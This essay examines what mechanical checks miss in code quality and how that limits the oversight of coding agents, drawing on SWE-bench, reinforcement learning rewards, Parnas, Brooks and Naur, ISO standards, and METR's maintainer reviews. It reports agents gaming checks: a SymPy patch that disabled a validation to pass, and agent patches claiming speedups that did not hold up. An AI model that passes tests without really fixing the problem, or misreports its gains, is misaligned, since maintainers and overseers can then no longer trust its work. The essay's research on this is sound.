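# Software quality that tests and type checkers cannot verify, and the oversight of coding agents

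## What tests, type checkers and linters can establish

Software quality has two broad parts. A program should do what its users need, and other programmers should be able to understand it and build on it; Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines good code in nearly these terms. Programmers check the first part largely with tests, type checkers, linters and proof checkers. Each of these is a mechanical check, a fixed procedure that takes in code and returns a result without anyone's judgement. The second part covers how easily people can change the code later, how well it follows the project's conventions and how sensibly it divides work among its parts. Projects have mostly relied on people reading the code to judge these qualities.

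This arrangement developed when people also wrote the code. Coding agents, language models that read, edit and run code over many steps with little human direction, now write much of it. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) cites company reports that generative AI produces 75% of Google's new code and close to 30% of Microsoft's codebase. How well anyone can oversee such agents depends first on what a passing mechanical check establishes.

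### From a task to a merged change

Take a small application for sharing restaurant bills. One of its functions, written in the language Python, divides a total in cents among the people at the table:

```python
def split_bill(total: int, people: int) -> list[int]:
    share = total // people
    return [share] * people
```

The operator `//` divides and discards the remainder. For a bill of 900 cents and three people, the function returns three shares of 300. For 1000 cents it returns three shares of 333, one cent too few in total. A user notices and files an issue, a written report on the project's public tracker, saying that ten dollars split three ways adds up to only $9.99.

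Someone gives the issue to a coding agent, which works in a copy of the repository (the project's files and their history). The agent searches for the function, reads the files that call it, perhaps runs it on 1000 and 3 to reproduce the fault, and edits it. It then runs the project's tests and edits again if any fail. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, 2026) lists test runners, debuggers and version control among the tools that agents use. Many projects also keep standing instructions for agents in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

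The agent's work ends in a patch, a proposed set of changes to the codebase. Here it replaces two lines:

```diff
-    share = total // people
-    return [share] * people
+    share, extra = divmod(total, people)
+    return [share + 1] * extra + [share] * (people - extra)
```

`divmod` returns both the quotient and the remainder. Dividing 1,000 cents among three people gives 333 each with 1 left over, so the first person pays 334 and the others pay 333.

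The agent then opens a pull request, which submits the patch for review before anyone merges it into the project's main code. On many projects, this automatically starts the mechanical checks. A maintainer, who decides what goes into the project and looks after it afterwards, reads the patch and merges it, asks for changes or rejects it. Agents now open pull requests on a large scale. The public dataset that Voria and colleagues plan to study holds 932,791 pull requests involving agent-generated code.

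### What a pass means

A test runs the code on inputs that someone chose and compares the output with an answer that someone wrote down. Suppose the project had this one:

```python
assert split_bill(900, 3) == [300, 300, 300]
```

The faulty function passes this test and would pass any number of similar ones, because it is right whenever the bill divides evenly. A pass establishes only that the output matched on this input and this machine. A second test with 1000 cents exposes the fault. The patched function passes both tests but still crashes when called with zero people, a case neither test covers. Programmers can generate thousands of random bills and check that the shares always add up to the total, but this still tests only a sample of the possible bills.

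Someone also has to choose the expected answer. Whoever writes a test that requires `[334, 333, 333]` decides who pays the odd cent, a question the issue left open.

Type checkers, unlike tests, examine a program's text without running it, an approach called static analysis. The annotations in the first line of `split_bill` declare that it takes two whole numbers and returns a list of whole numbers. A type checker examines every call to the function in the program and reports any that break this declaration, such as `split_bill("1000", 3)`, where the first value is text. A pass therefore covers all inputs, including those no tester thought of, but it rules out only one class of error, the use of a value of the wrong kind. The original function passes because 333 and 334 are both whole numbers. A call with zero people also passes, as does one that supplies dollars where the function expects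 cents. The checker could catch that last mistake if the programmer declared a separate type for cents. In Python the guarantee is also incomplete because annotations are optional and a programmer can exempt any value from checking.

A linter is another form of static analysis. It matches patterns in the program's text or grammatical structure, such as an imported library that the file never uses, a variable that nothing reads, or a function name with capitals where the convention is lower case. Some pattern-matching tools look for more serious problems. Xia and Miller ran Semgrep, which uses rules to search source code for security weaknesses, and OSV-Scanner, which looks for known vulnerabilities in a project's outside packages. A pass from any of these tools means that it found none of the patterns on its list. If the agent had renamed `split_bill` to `do_stuff`, a linter that enforces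 lower-case names would still have passed it.

The proof checker is the strongest of the four. It takes a specification, which states in formal language what must hold, and a proof, and it confirms that each step of the proof follows from the earlier ones. The specification can be a mathematical theorem or a claim about a program. For the bill splitter, the specification might be that for every total of zero or more and every group of at least one person, the list has one share per person, the shares add up to the total, and no two shares differ by more than a cent. The original function cannot meet this specification. The patched one meets it for every bill and group that the specification covers, which no amount of testing could show.

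The value of the proof then depends on the specification. Without the last condition, a function that charges the whole bill to the first person would satisfy it. Even with all three conditions, the program may still be the wrong one if the users wanted whoever booked the table to pay the odd cents, or wanted each person to pay for what they ordered. The specification also doesn't cover a group of zero. A programmer who proves the result in a proof language such as Lean has proved it only for the Lean version, and needs a further argument that the Python version behaves the same way. Because the specification covers only results, six copies of the function in six files, each handing out the cents one at a time in a slow loop, would satisfy it equally well.

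Projects rely on the judgement of a model or a person for questions that fixed rules leave open. An LLM judge is a language model used to grade code or other output against stated criteria. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes judges that score one item, compare two or rank several. LLM judges can assess readability or usefulness, but they make errors, and their verdicts can vary between runs. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) gave a pair of judges the same prompt twice, and the joint verdict changed on 6 of 138 tasks.

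In code review, someone other than the author of a pull request reads it, comments on it, asks for changes, and approves or rejects it. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) lists its purposes as finding defects, keeping to the design, spreading knowledge of the code, and supporting security, ownership, maintainability and accountability.

### How benchmarks grade a patch with hidden tests

Tests influence coding agents more than the other checks do, because the field's standard benchmarks consist of tests. The model for these benchmarks is *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, then ran the tests before and after each human fix. They kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

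The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the tests that will be used to grade its patch. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes how the grader then applies the patch to a clean copy of the repository, adds the developers' test changes and runs two sets of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed both times and check that the patch hasn't broken something else; Jimenez and colleagues counted a median of 51 of these per task. The patch must pass every test in both sets, so a partial fix scores the same as no fix.

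If the bill splitter were a SWE-bench task, the test with 1000 cents would be fail-to-pass and the one with 900 would be pass-to-pass. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers screen the tasks and published a subset of 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* takes success on the fail-to-pass tests to mean that the edit solves the issue, and success on the pass-to-pass tests to mean that it has not broken unrelated code. Tests on a sample of inputs cannot establish either conclusion.

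A patch that hands the whole remainder to the first person returns `[334, 333, 333]` for the hidden test and passes. But when it splits the same bill among seven people, the first pays 148 cents and everyone else pays 142. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found real cases of this kind, in which incorrect patches passed all the developers' tests. Aggarwal and Hu cite a later project, SWE-ABS, which produced stronger tests for Verified and applied them to the 30 best submissions. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted, and all 30 submissions changed rank.

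Hidden tests can also reject correct patches. A patch that gives the odd cent to the last person at the table resolves the user's complaint but fails, because the test accepts only `[334, 333, 333]`. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 Verified tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct fix need not share, and in another 18.8% they checked functionality that the task description never mentioned. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, but the description does not contain that name, so a working fix that calls its function anything else fails before any test runs.

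Those 138 were the hard cases, where one would expect more faulty tests. Aggarwal and Hu checked whole benchmarks with two LLM judges, flagging a task's tests as too strict only when both judges agreed. They flagged 23% of tasks in Verified and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer, similar benchmark. After a model loosened the flagged tests on Verified, 61% of 2,186 previously failed patches passed. Some of that gain probably came only from making the tests easier. When the model was made to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed, though that is still far below 61%.

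OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation after estimating in its own audit that about 30% of the tasks were broken. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on the audit, lists overly strict tests among the main faults. For 9.4% of the tasks, though, human reviewers most often chose the opposite fault, tests that checked too little of the requested feature and could pass an incomplete fix.

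A benchmark score is the share of tasks on which an agent's patches passed a particular set of tests. It does not measure whether a maintainer would have merged those patches.

### Why coding agents raise the stakes

Unlike human programmers, who also work with imperfect tests, coding agents learn to program largely by having tests score them millions of times. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scored well. For the coding experiments in *Li²SAO* (2026), the scorer applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the repository, restores the protected test files and runs the tests. The reward is 1 if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test succeeds, and 0 otherwise. *CodeMidas* (2026) also bases its reward on running tests, which are synthesized, and uses no learned grader.

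Under a reward like this, the two-line patch to `split_bill` and a long version with six copies of the same loop both get a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't train the agent to prefer the first. The agent may prefer it anyway because it was trained on a lot of good human code before this stage. Some researchers also add other signals. *CodeMidas* mentions work that scores patches against written criteria without running tests. Companies publish little about how they train their strongest models, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much that training relies on tests.

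Agents also strain code review by writing code faster than people can read it. Osmani (2026) writes in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged as of May. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but line counts are close to the right measure of review work, since someone has to read each line.

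In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied a wider group of companies, using records from an engineering analytics platform and differences in when firms adopted AI tools. In the August version of their paper, covering 718 firms, coding agents raised coding productivity, but code review kept some of that gain from reaching finished software. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives figures from a November revision covering 655 firms. After a firm adopted agents, pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%.

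Review became slower and more thorough, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff, who had expected reviewers to start approving patches with little scrutiny, concedes that the data suggest otherwise. The firms in the data pay to have their engineering measured, so they may be more disciplined than most.

Xia and Miller followed agent-written and human-written code in 182 open-source repositories after it was merged. Agent-written code needed corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 46% higher rate than human-written code. Projects that merged more code without review also had a heavier maintenance burden from agent code, by roughly 6% for every ten percentage points of code merged unreviewed. This is a correlation, and projects that skip review may be careless in other ways too.

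## Qualities of code that these checks miss

Suppose the bill-sharing application has six screens that each split a bill. One agent corrects the shared `split_bill` function and makes all six screens call it. Another agent pastes the same corrected lines into each screen. Users cannot tell the two versions apart, since every bill comes out the same. Later the developers decide that whoever booked the table should pay the odd cents. A programmer can make that change by editing one function in the first version, but has to find and edit six copies in the second. If they miss one, the application will show different amounts for the same dinner.

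Tests cannot distinguish the two versions, and neither can a proof that the program's results meet a specification. But the versions differ in maintainability, which is how easily and safely people can understand the code and change it later. A check that depends only on behaviour must give the same result for any two programs that behave identically, so it cannot determine maintainability.

A program that fails many tests may well be hard to maintain too, because tangled code probably has more bugs. But when two patches both pass every test, the tests give no reason to prefer either one. People review contributions to Mathlib, the main mathematics library for the proof language Lean, even though the computer checks every proof.

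AI models produce pairs like this in practice. In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 23 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models to extend a small C++ function called `add`, which had to handle whole numbers first, then two kinds of decimal number, then very large whole numbers. Most configurations wrote a separate copy of the function for each type, while others wrote a single generic definition that works for any type. Both designs passed all the tests. If the project later needs a fifth type, developers will have to add another copy to the first design but won't have to change the second.

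### Why Rice's theorem is not the obstacle

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't. This well-known limit on checking programs is easy to mistake for the difficulty discussed here.

The proof starts by supposing that a checker can always tell whether a program splits bills correctly. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P and then splits the bill correctly. The new program is a correct bill splitter if and only if P finishes, so we could use the checker to tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

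Rice's theorem applies to how programs behave, which is the part of quality that tests and proofs check. Even for behaviour, it rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. A proof checker avoids this limit because someone supplies the proof, and a type checker avoids it by rejecting some harmless programs along with the faulty ones.

Maintainability depends on a program's text and setting, and Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of text. A short script can decide for any program whether a file has more than 500 lines or whether two files share the same 40 lines. But nobody has found a property of the text that is equivalent to maintainability, because maintainability also depends on who will read the code and what they will need to change.

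Rice's theorem does apply to the narrower question of whether a new function computes the same thing as an existing one, because that is a question about behaviour. So no tool can find every case in which a programmer has rewritten something the project already had.

### Parnas's two index programs

Programs that behave identically can have very different designs. Parnas's classic paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) demonstrates this with a program that builds an index from lines of text. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, so "the quick fox" also yields "quick fox the" and "fox the quick". It then prints all these lines in alphabetical order. A good programmer could write it in a week or two.

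Parnas divided the program in two ways into modules, which are parts that different people can work on separately. The first division follows the order of processing. One module reads the input, one makes the shifts, one sorts them, one prints the result, and a fifth runs the others in turn. The modules share data through tables in memory, so the code in each depends on exactly how those tables store the text. Parnas thought most programmers would divide the program roughly this way.

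In the second division, each module hides a design decision from the others. A line-storage module holds the text, and the other modules access it only by calling functions, such as one that returns a given character of a given word in a given line. Their code doesn't depend on how the text is stored. Parnas called this criterion information hiding, and he compared the two divisions on five decisions that developers might well want to change.

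| Decision that changes | Modules affected when divided by processing step | Modules affected when divided by hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifted lines instead of full copies | Shifting, sorting and output | Shifting |
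| Sorting everything before printing starts | Sorting and output | Sorting |

Parnas pointed out that the two programs could even be identical once assembled into machine code. An instruction-by-instruction check of the assembled programs would then find no difference either, because they would differ only in the form that people read and edit.

The comparison is limited as evidence. Parnas chose the five changes himself, and a project that only changed its input format would gain nothing from the second design. He described his view that the second design is easier to understand as subjective, and he conceded that it would usually run more slowly unless programmers implemented it in an unusual way. He also found what he called a design error in it, though the program worked. He had specified that the shifting module deliver the shifted lines in a particular order, which no other module needed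 and which ruled out some later improvements.

### Eight qualities and what makes them hard to check

Maintainability is one of several qualities that matter to maintainers but that tests don't verify. These qualities are hard to check mechanically for five main reasons, and more than one reason applies to most of them.

Often there is no written specification to compare the code with. People who file issues rarely mention that the fix should leave unrelated files alone, or that the project already has a function for reading amounts of money.

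Code quality also depends on each project's conventions. Some projects report an error by raising an exception, which interrupts the program until other code handles it, while others return a special value. Either can be good practice, so a rule that suits one project gives wrong results in another.

Which design is better can also depend on future changes that nobody has asked for yet. The generic `add` function is better if more types of number will be added later. If not, four one-line definitions do little harm, and some readers will find them clearer.

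The reader makes a difference too. An experienced Python programmer understands `divmod` at a glance, while a beginner has to look it up.

Finally, some faults become visible only across many patches. Adding one special case to a function is usually harmless, but after thirty, the function is very hard to follow, even though each patch looked reasonable at the time.

The table applies these reasons to eight qualities, with examples from the bill-sharing application. The last column shows how much of each quality a mechanical check can verify.

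| Quality | Example of a failure | Main reasons it resists checking | Partly checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability: how easily a person can follow the code | A function that splits bills has the name `do_stuff` | Reader | Yes: name formats, line length, deep nesting |
| Maintainability: how cheaply and safely people can understand and change it | Forty files assume that every currency has cents, and the project wants to add the yen | Future changes; reader | Yes: file size, copied code, circular dependencies |
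| Idiomatic consistency: how far code is written the way its language community and project write it | A patch returns an error value where the rest of the project raises exceptions | Local convention; no written specification | Yes: formatting, and any convention that someone has turned into a rule |
| Design coherence: how far the parts follow one consistent plan | One screen calculates tips itself, while a billing module does all the other arithmetic | No written specification; many patches | Yes: forbidden dependencies, once someone has listed them |
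| Reuse of existing code | A patch adds a second function for reading amounts of money | No written specification; many patches | Yes: near-identical text, but not the same job done differently |
| Restraint in scope: changing only what the task needs | The fix for the odd cent also reformats thirty files | No written specification; local convention | Yes: number of files and lines changed |
| Meaningful tests | A new test confirms only that `split_bill` returns a list | No written specification; future changes | Yes: whether tests run the code and notice planted faults |
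| Recorded rationale: an explanation of why the code is as it is | Nothing explains why the first person pays the odd cent | Reader; future changes | Barely: whether an explanation exists |

The partial checks measure something related to the quality, but the two can differ widely. A patch that touches thirty files may be careless, or it may rename a function that thirty files call. In mutation testing, a tool plants small faults in the code and counts how many the tests catch. This would expose the weak test in the table, which still passes when `split_bill` is faulty because the function still returns a list. It wouldn't reveal a mistake about who should pay if the tests and the code both contain it.

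Checking whether an agent has reused existing code can require detailed knowledge of the project. In another task from Zhu and colleagues, the program already had code that read and validated filters for records. The agent had to add a short form for these filters, `status=open, priority=3`. A good solution converts the short form into the program's existing representation and passes it to the existing code. A shortcut is to write a second parser with its own validation. To catch this shortcut, the researchers wrote a check specific to the task, which looks for signs such as certain number-parsing functions in the wrong files. They could write it because they had built the repository themselves and knew which code the agent should reuse.

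### Brooks and Naur on what holds a design together

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) called design coherence "conceptual integrity" and considered it the most important matter in system design. He preferred to leave out even a good feature if it didn't fit the system's basic ideas. His example was the cathedral at Reims, where eight generations of builders each gave up some of their own ideas to keep to one plan. Fowler's *Mythical Man Month* (2026), a rereading of Brooks's book, describes conceptual integrity as perhaps its most enduring lesson.

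Brooks was mainly concerned with the design that users see, such as a system's commands and manuals, and argued chiefly that unity makes a system easier to use. But he also saw effects on the people building it. When IBM was planning OS/360, a large operating system whose development he managed, ten designers offered to write the specifications in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of a group of 150 programmers offered to do it on time, and Brooks chose the larger group. Their specifications were still three months late, and much worse. He estimated that the resulting lack of unity added a year to debugging, and wrote that it made the system far more costly to build and change.

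That is one manager's account of one project, OS/360, with no comparable project to check it against. Still, it suggests why reviewing one patch at a time can miss incoherence. Brooks complained about systems full of "many good but independent and uncoordinated ideas", and each of those ideas might pass review on its own.

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) questioned whether a program's text can convey its design at all. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the activity it serves, justify why it is written the way it is, and see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur considered building this understanding the real work of programming, and the code and documents secondary products.

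His main example was a good compiler written by group A. Group B wanted to extend it for a larger language and a different computer, and received the annotated code, full documentation, written design discussions and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major proposals, group B ignored facilities discussed at length in the documentation and instead added patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw the problem at once and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

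Naur concluded that programmers can usually make a given change in many correct ways, but that only some of these fit the program's theory. He held that only someone who has the theory can tell which ones do. To see where a change belongs, a programmer has to recognise how one situation in the world resembles another, and Naur thought that no list of criteria could capture this resemblance, any more than it could capture the likeness between two faces or tunes. He also borrowed Ryle's argument that following a rule well can't depend on obeying further rules, because people can follow those well or badly too, and so would need still more rules, without end.

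Naur's comparison with faces no longer supports part of his argument, because computers now learn to recognise faces from examples, without anyone stating the criteria. His argument is therefore stronger against fixed rules, such as those in a linter, than against trained models.

Naur also held that new programmers cannot recover a program's theory from its text and documentation alone. A coding agent that starts with only a repository and its instruction file is roughly in group B's position, but without group A to consult. Whether the agent can work out enough of the design from the text is an empirical question. Naur's cases came from his own experience and that of people he knew, and involved only human programmers.

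### The case for counting

Many software engineers and standards bodies take the more practical view that quality has parts people can define and often measure. Static analysis examines the source text, so it can distinguish programs that behave identically. A tool that looks for copied code could find the six pasted copies of the bill-splitting code, if someone set its minimum match length low enough to detect two-line copies.

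The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 supplies the definitions. Its 2023 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024) reproduces unchanged, divides the quality of a product into nine characteristics. One is maintainability, which the standard defines by how well and how cheaply "the intended maintainers" can modify the product. The standard splits it into five parts:

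- modularity, which keeps a change in one component from affecting others
- reusability, which lets people use parts of the product in other systems
- analysability, which helps people work out what a change will affect or where a fault lies
- modifiability, which lets people change the product without introducing defects or lowering its quality
- testability, which lets people design and run a test of whether the product meets a requirement

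This breakdown is more useful to a reviewer than a general impression of good code. But the definition refers to the intended maintainers, so the same code can be maintainable for one team and not for another. Maintainability is the only one of the nine characteristics that the standard links to the work of maintainers but not to the experience of the product's main users.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25023, defines measures for these parts. A January 2026 draft, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), includes a measure of modularity: the share of modules whose cyclomatic complexity, a count based on the branches in the code, stays under a threshold set by each project. One measure of modifiability compares the time each change took with the expected time, so it can be calculated only after the changes are made. The expected time may come from historical data. If that means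 the project's own past, a codebase in which every change has always been slow could still score well.

ISO/IEC 5055 measures software quality by counting weaknesses in the source code. *Measuring the Structural Quality of Software Systems* (Curtis, Martin and Douziech, 2022) explains that the standard describes 138 weaknesses that static analysis can detect, 29 of them for maintainability. The score for each quality characteristic, such as maintainability, is the number of weaknesses found. Projects can divide this count by the size of the code to compare systems. The weaknesses listed in the standard, *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2021), include copied code, circular dependencies between modules, functions with too many parameters, code that never runs and overlong files. A customer can write limits on these counts into a contract, which would be difficult with a criterion such as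 conceptual integrity.

Curtis directs the consortium that first developed the standard, so this is an account by its advocates. About 80 software professionals helped choose the weaknesses and develop the measures. They counted a weakness as severe if they believed leaving it in would damage operations or make the software too expensive to own. The list reflects informed opinion about what raises costs, and Curtis and colleagues expect some items to come off it as more evidence becomes available. They also acknowledge that the severity of a weakness depends on where it is in a system.

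Some items need human input before a tool can check them. CISQ's *Software Quality Standards* page lists "compliance with initial architecture design" among the practices that affect maintainability, but a tool can check this only after someone has recorded the design.

If Parnas's index program were written in a modern language, his first division of it might well break one of the 29 maintainability rules, the one against code in one class (a unit that groups data with the functions that use it) directly accessing another class's data. A tool can therefore count some violations of information hiding. But his second division would probably pass despite its design error, because promising the shifted lines in a fixed order breaks no general rule. To see the error, Parnas had to think of a later version of the program that would need a different order.

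## What maintainers reject in patches that pass the tests

A maintainer may still merge code that lacks some of these qualities, so listing them does not show how many passing patches a project would reject. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published the most careful estimate so far, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. It concerns wrongly accepted patches, which pass a check but which a competent maintainer would reject.

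### Four maintainers and 343 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers by email. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models. The oldest model dates from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

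METR put each patch into a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed it on GitHub as they would a real pull request, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it. They accepted the patch or asked for changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. METR deleted leftover debugging files from the models' patches and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, and both choices favoured the models.

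Among the AI patches METR mixed 47 human ones, all of which the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

That figure measures noise in reviewers' decisions. Most of the disagreement seems to be about finishing touches, because the maintainers rated the human patches about 90% of the way to mergeable on average. METR treats 68% as the rate at which these reviewers accept good patches, and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, since every human patch passes the tests.

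Before the adjustment, the models scored on average 34.9 percentage points higher with the tests than with the maintainers. Afterwards the gap was 24.2 points. Together the two figures imply the averages behind them:

| | Tests | Maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw share of tasks | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| Divided by the human baseline | 57.6 / 1.00 = 57.6% | 22.7 / 0.68 = 33.4% | 24.2 points |

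On these averages, the maintainers rejected about 61% of the patches that passed the tests. The adjustment lowers this to about 42%, which METR describes as roughly half.

METR's error margins don't account for uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human patches, chance alone could put the true acceptance rate anywhere between about 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches as code already in their projects. If that made them more lenient, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap too large, though there would still be a gap under any plausible baseline.

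The gap also appears in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the high figure for pytest may be due to either the project's standards or the reviewer's. METR also tried a lower bar, counting any patch rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met it, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

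METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. As a check, maintainers looked at 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid fix for only one issue. But METR had not chosen these patches at random, and Aggarwal and Hu found that overly strict tests are fairly common in Verified. The assumption probably makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is.

### The reasons they gave

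The maintainers assigned each rejection to one of three main categories. "Code quality" covered patches that were verbose or ignored the project's standards. "Breaks other code" meant the patch broke something unrelated to the issue. "Core functionality" meant the patch did not properly fix the issue or had bugs of its own.

The mix of outcomes varied by model. The table also gives METR's estimates of each model's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

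| Model | Passing patches, from 95 tasks | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers | How the outcomes shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | Starting point |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | Many more patches passed the tests, but maintainers found core faults in more of them |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | Acceptance barely rose, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality |
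| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | Code quality was much weaker than in the Anthropic models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | Mostly better code quality than Claude Opus 4 |

The individual time horizons are rough estimates. Most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, so METR had to extrapolate, and the ranking of the models by maintainers' time horizon may not be meaningful. The large difference between the two columns is more reliable.

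Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer of the Java company Azul, says in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that the code-quality rejections probably reflect the maintainers' opinions. Some surely do, but the same reviewers also judged the human patches, and the gap that remains after adjusting for those patches is too large for taste alone to explain. Ritter also noticed that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code, and took the rejections as a sign that the projects may have too few tests.

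He is probably right about some of the rejections, because a "core functionality" failure in a patch that passed is a fault the tests missed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* gives an idea of how common such faults are in passing patches from three earlier agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human pull request changed. When Wang, Pradel and Liu ran all the project's test files, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

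They then had a language model write new tests to find inputs on which an agent's patch and the human one behaved differently, and found such inputs for 29.6% of the patches. Because a patch can behave differently and still be correct, they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. In one case, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates where there were none. The agent's patch disabled the check in the mode where this happened, so SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

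An 11% rate of functional faults is far below the share of patches that METR's maintainers rejected. The comparison is loose, because the agents and projects differ and the researchers counted only patches they were sure about, but it suggests that both kinds of failure contribute to METR's gap. They need different remedies, since more thorough tests would catch the SymPy patch but not a patch that works and ignores the project's conventions.

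Maintainers also miss functional faults, so their approval is a poor substitute for running the program. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches in which coding agents claimed to make a program faster. Nine brought no significant gain on the main workload or slowed it down. Many of the patches came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old code.

### METR's earlier study of larger tasks

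The human patches for METR's SWE-bench tasks changed about 17 lines on average. METR's earlier *Research Update*, from August 2025, is a smaller study of much bigger changes, averaging over 500 lines. It covers 18 issues, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from hypothesis, a Python testing library. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, 1.3 hours on average.

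An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue several times without seeing the tests that would grade it. METR excluded runs in which the agent found the human solution on GitHub. The agent passed the human-written tests in 38% of attempts (±19 points). METR's researchers then reviewed one attempt for each of 15 tasks, looking for five kinds of problem, and found that none of the 15 patches was ready to merge.

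| Problem | Among 11 patches that failed the tests | Among 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests for major parts | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 that needed any | 3 |
| Linting, formatting or typing errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

Every patch had at least three of the five problems, nine had at least four, and three had all five. Apart from core functionality, the problems were about as common in patches that passed as in those that failed, but only four patches passed, which is too few to establish much.

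Rejecting a patch does not always require subtle judgement. A linter or type checker can report the errors in the fourth row of the table. Three of the four passing patches had such errors, even though METR's instructions had told the agent to run the project's linting steps.

One patch to stdlib-js added a function that extracts part of a text without splitting an emoji made of several characters. The patch passed all 26 human-written test cases, but the agent had written a new helper instead of using `numGraphemeClusters`, an existing stdlib-js function that counts each such emoji as one unit. The agent also added redundant type checks.

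METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one of the passing patches mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the researchers who made them had not written the original code. Both projects have higher standards for documentation and tests than many smaller projects, so a passing patch may be ready to use in a project with lower standards.

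### Did the maintainers' verdicts improve more slowly?

In the March 2026 data, the test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the adjusted maintainers' scores. If that continued, benchmarks would overstate progress more each year. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference has a standard error of 5.5 points and isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The difference in trend also depends heavily on GPT-5, which passed the tests about as often as competing models but did badly in the maintainers' reviews. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art at their release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend ran the other way. The gap in level barely depends on any of this and is still 20.6 points without GPT-5.

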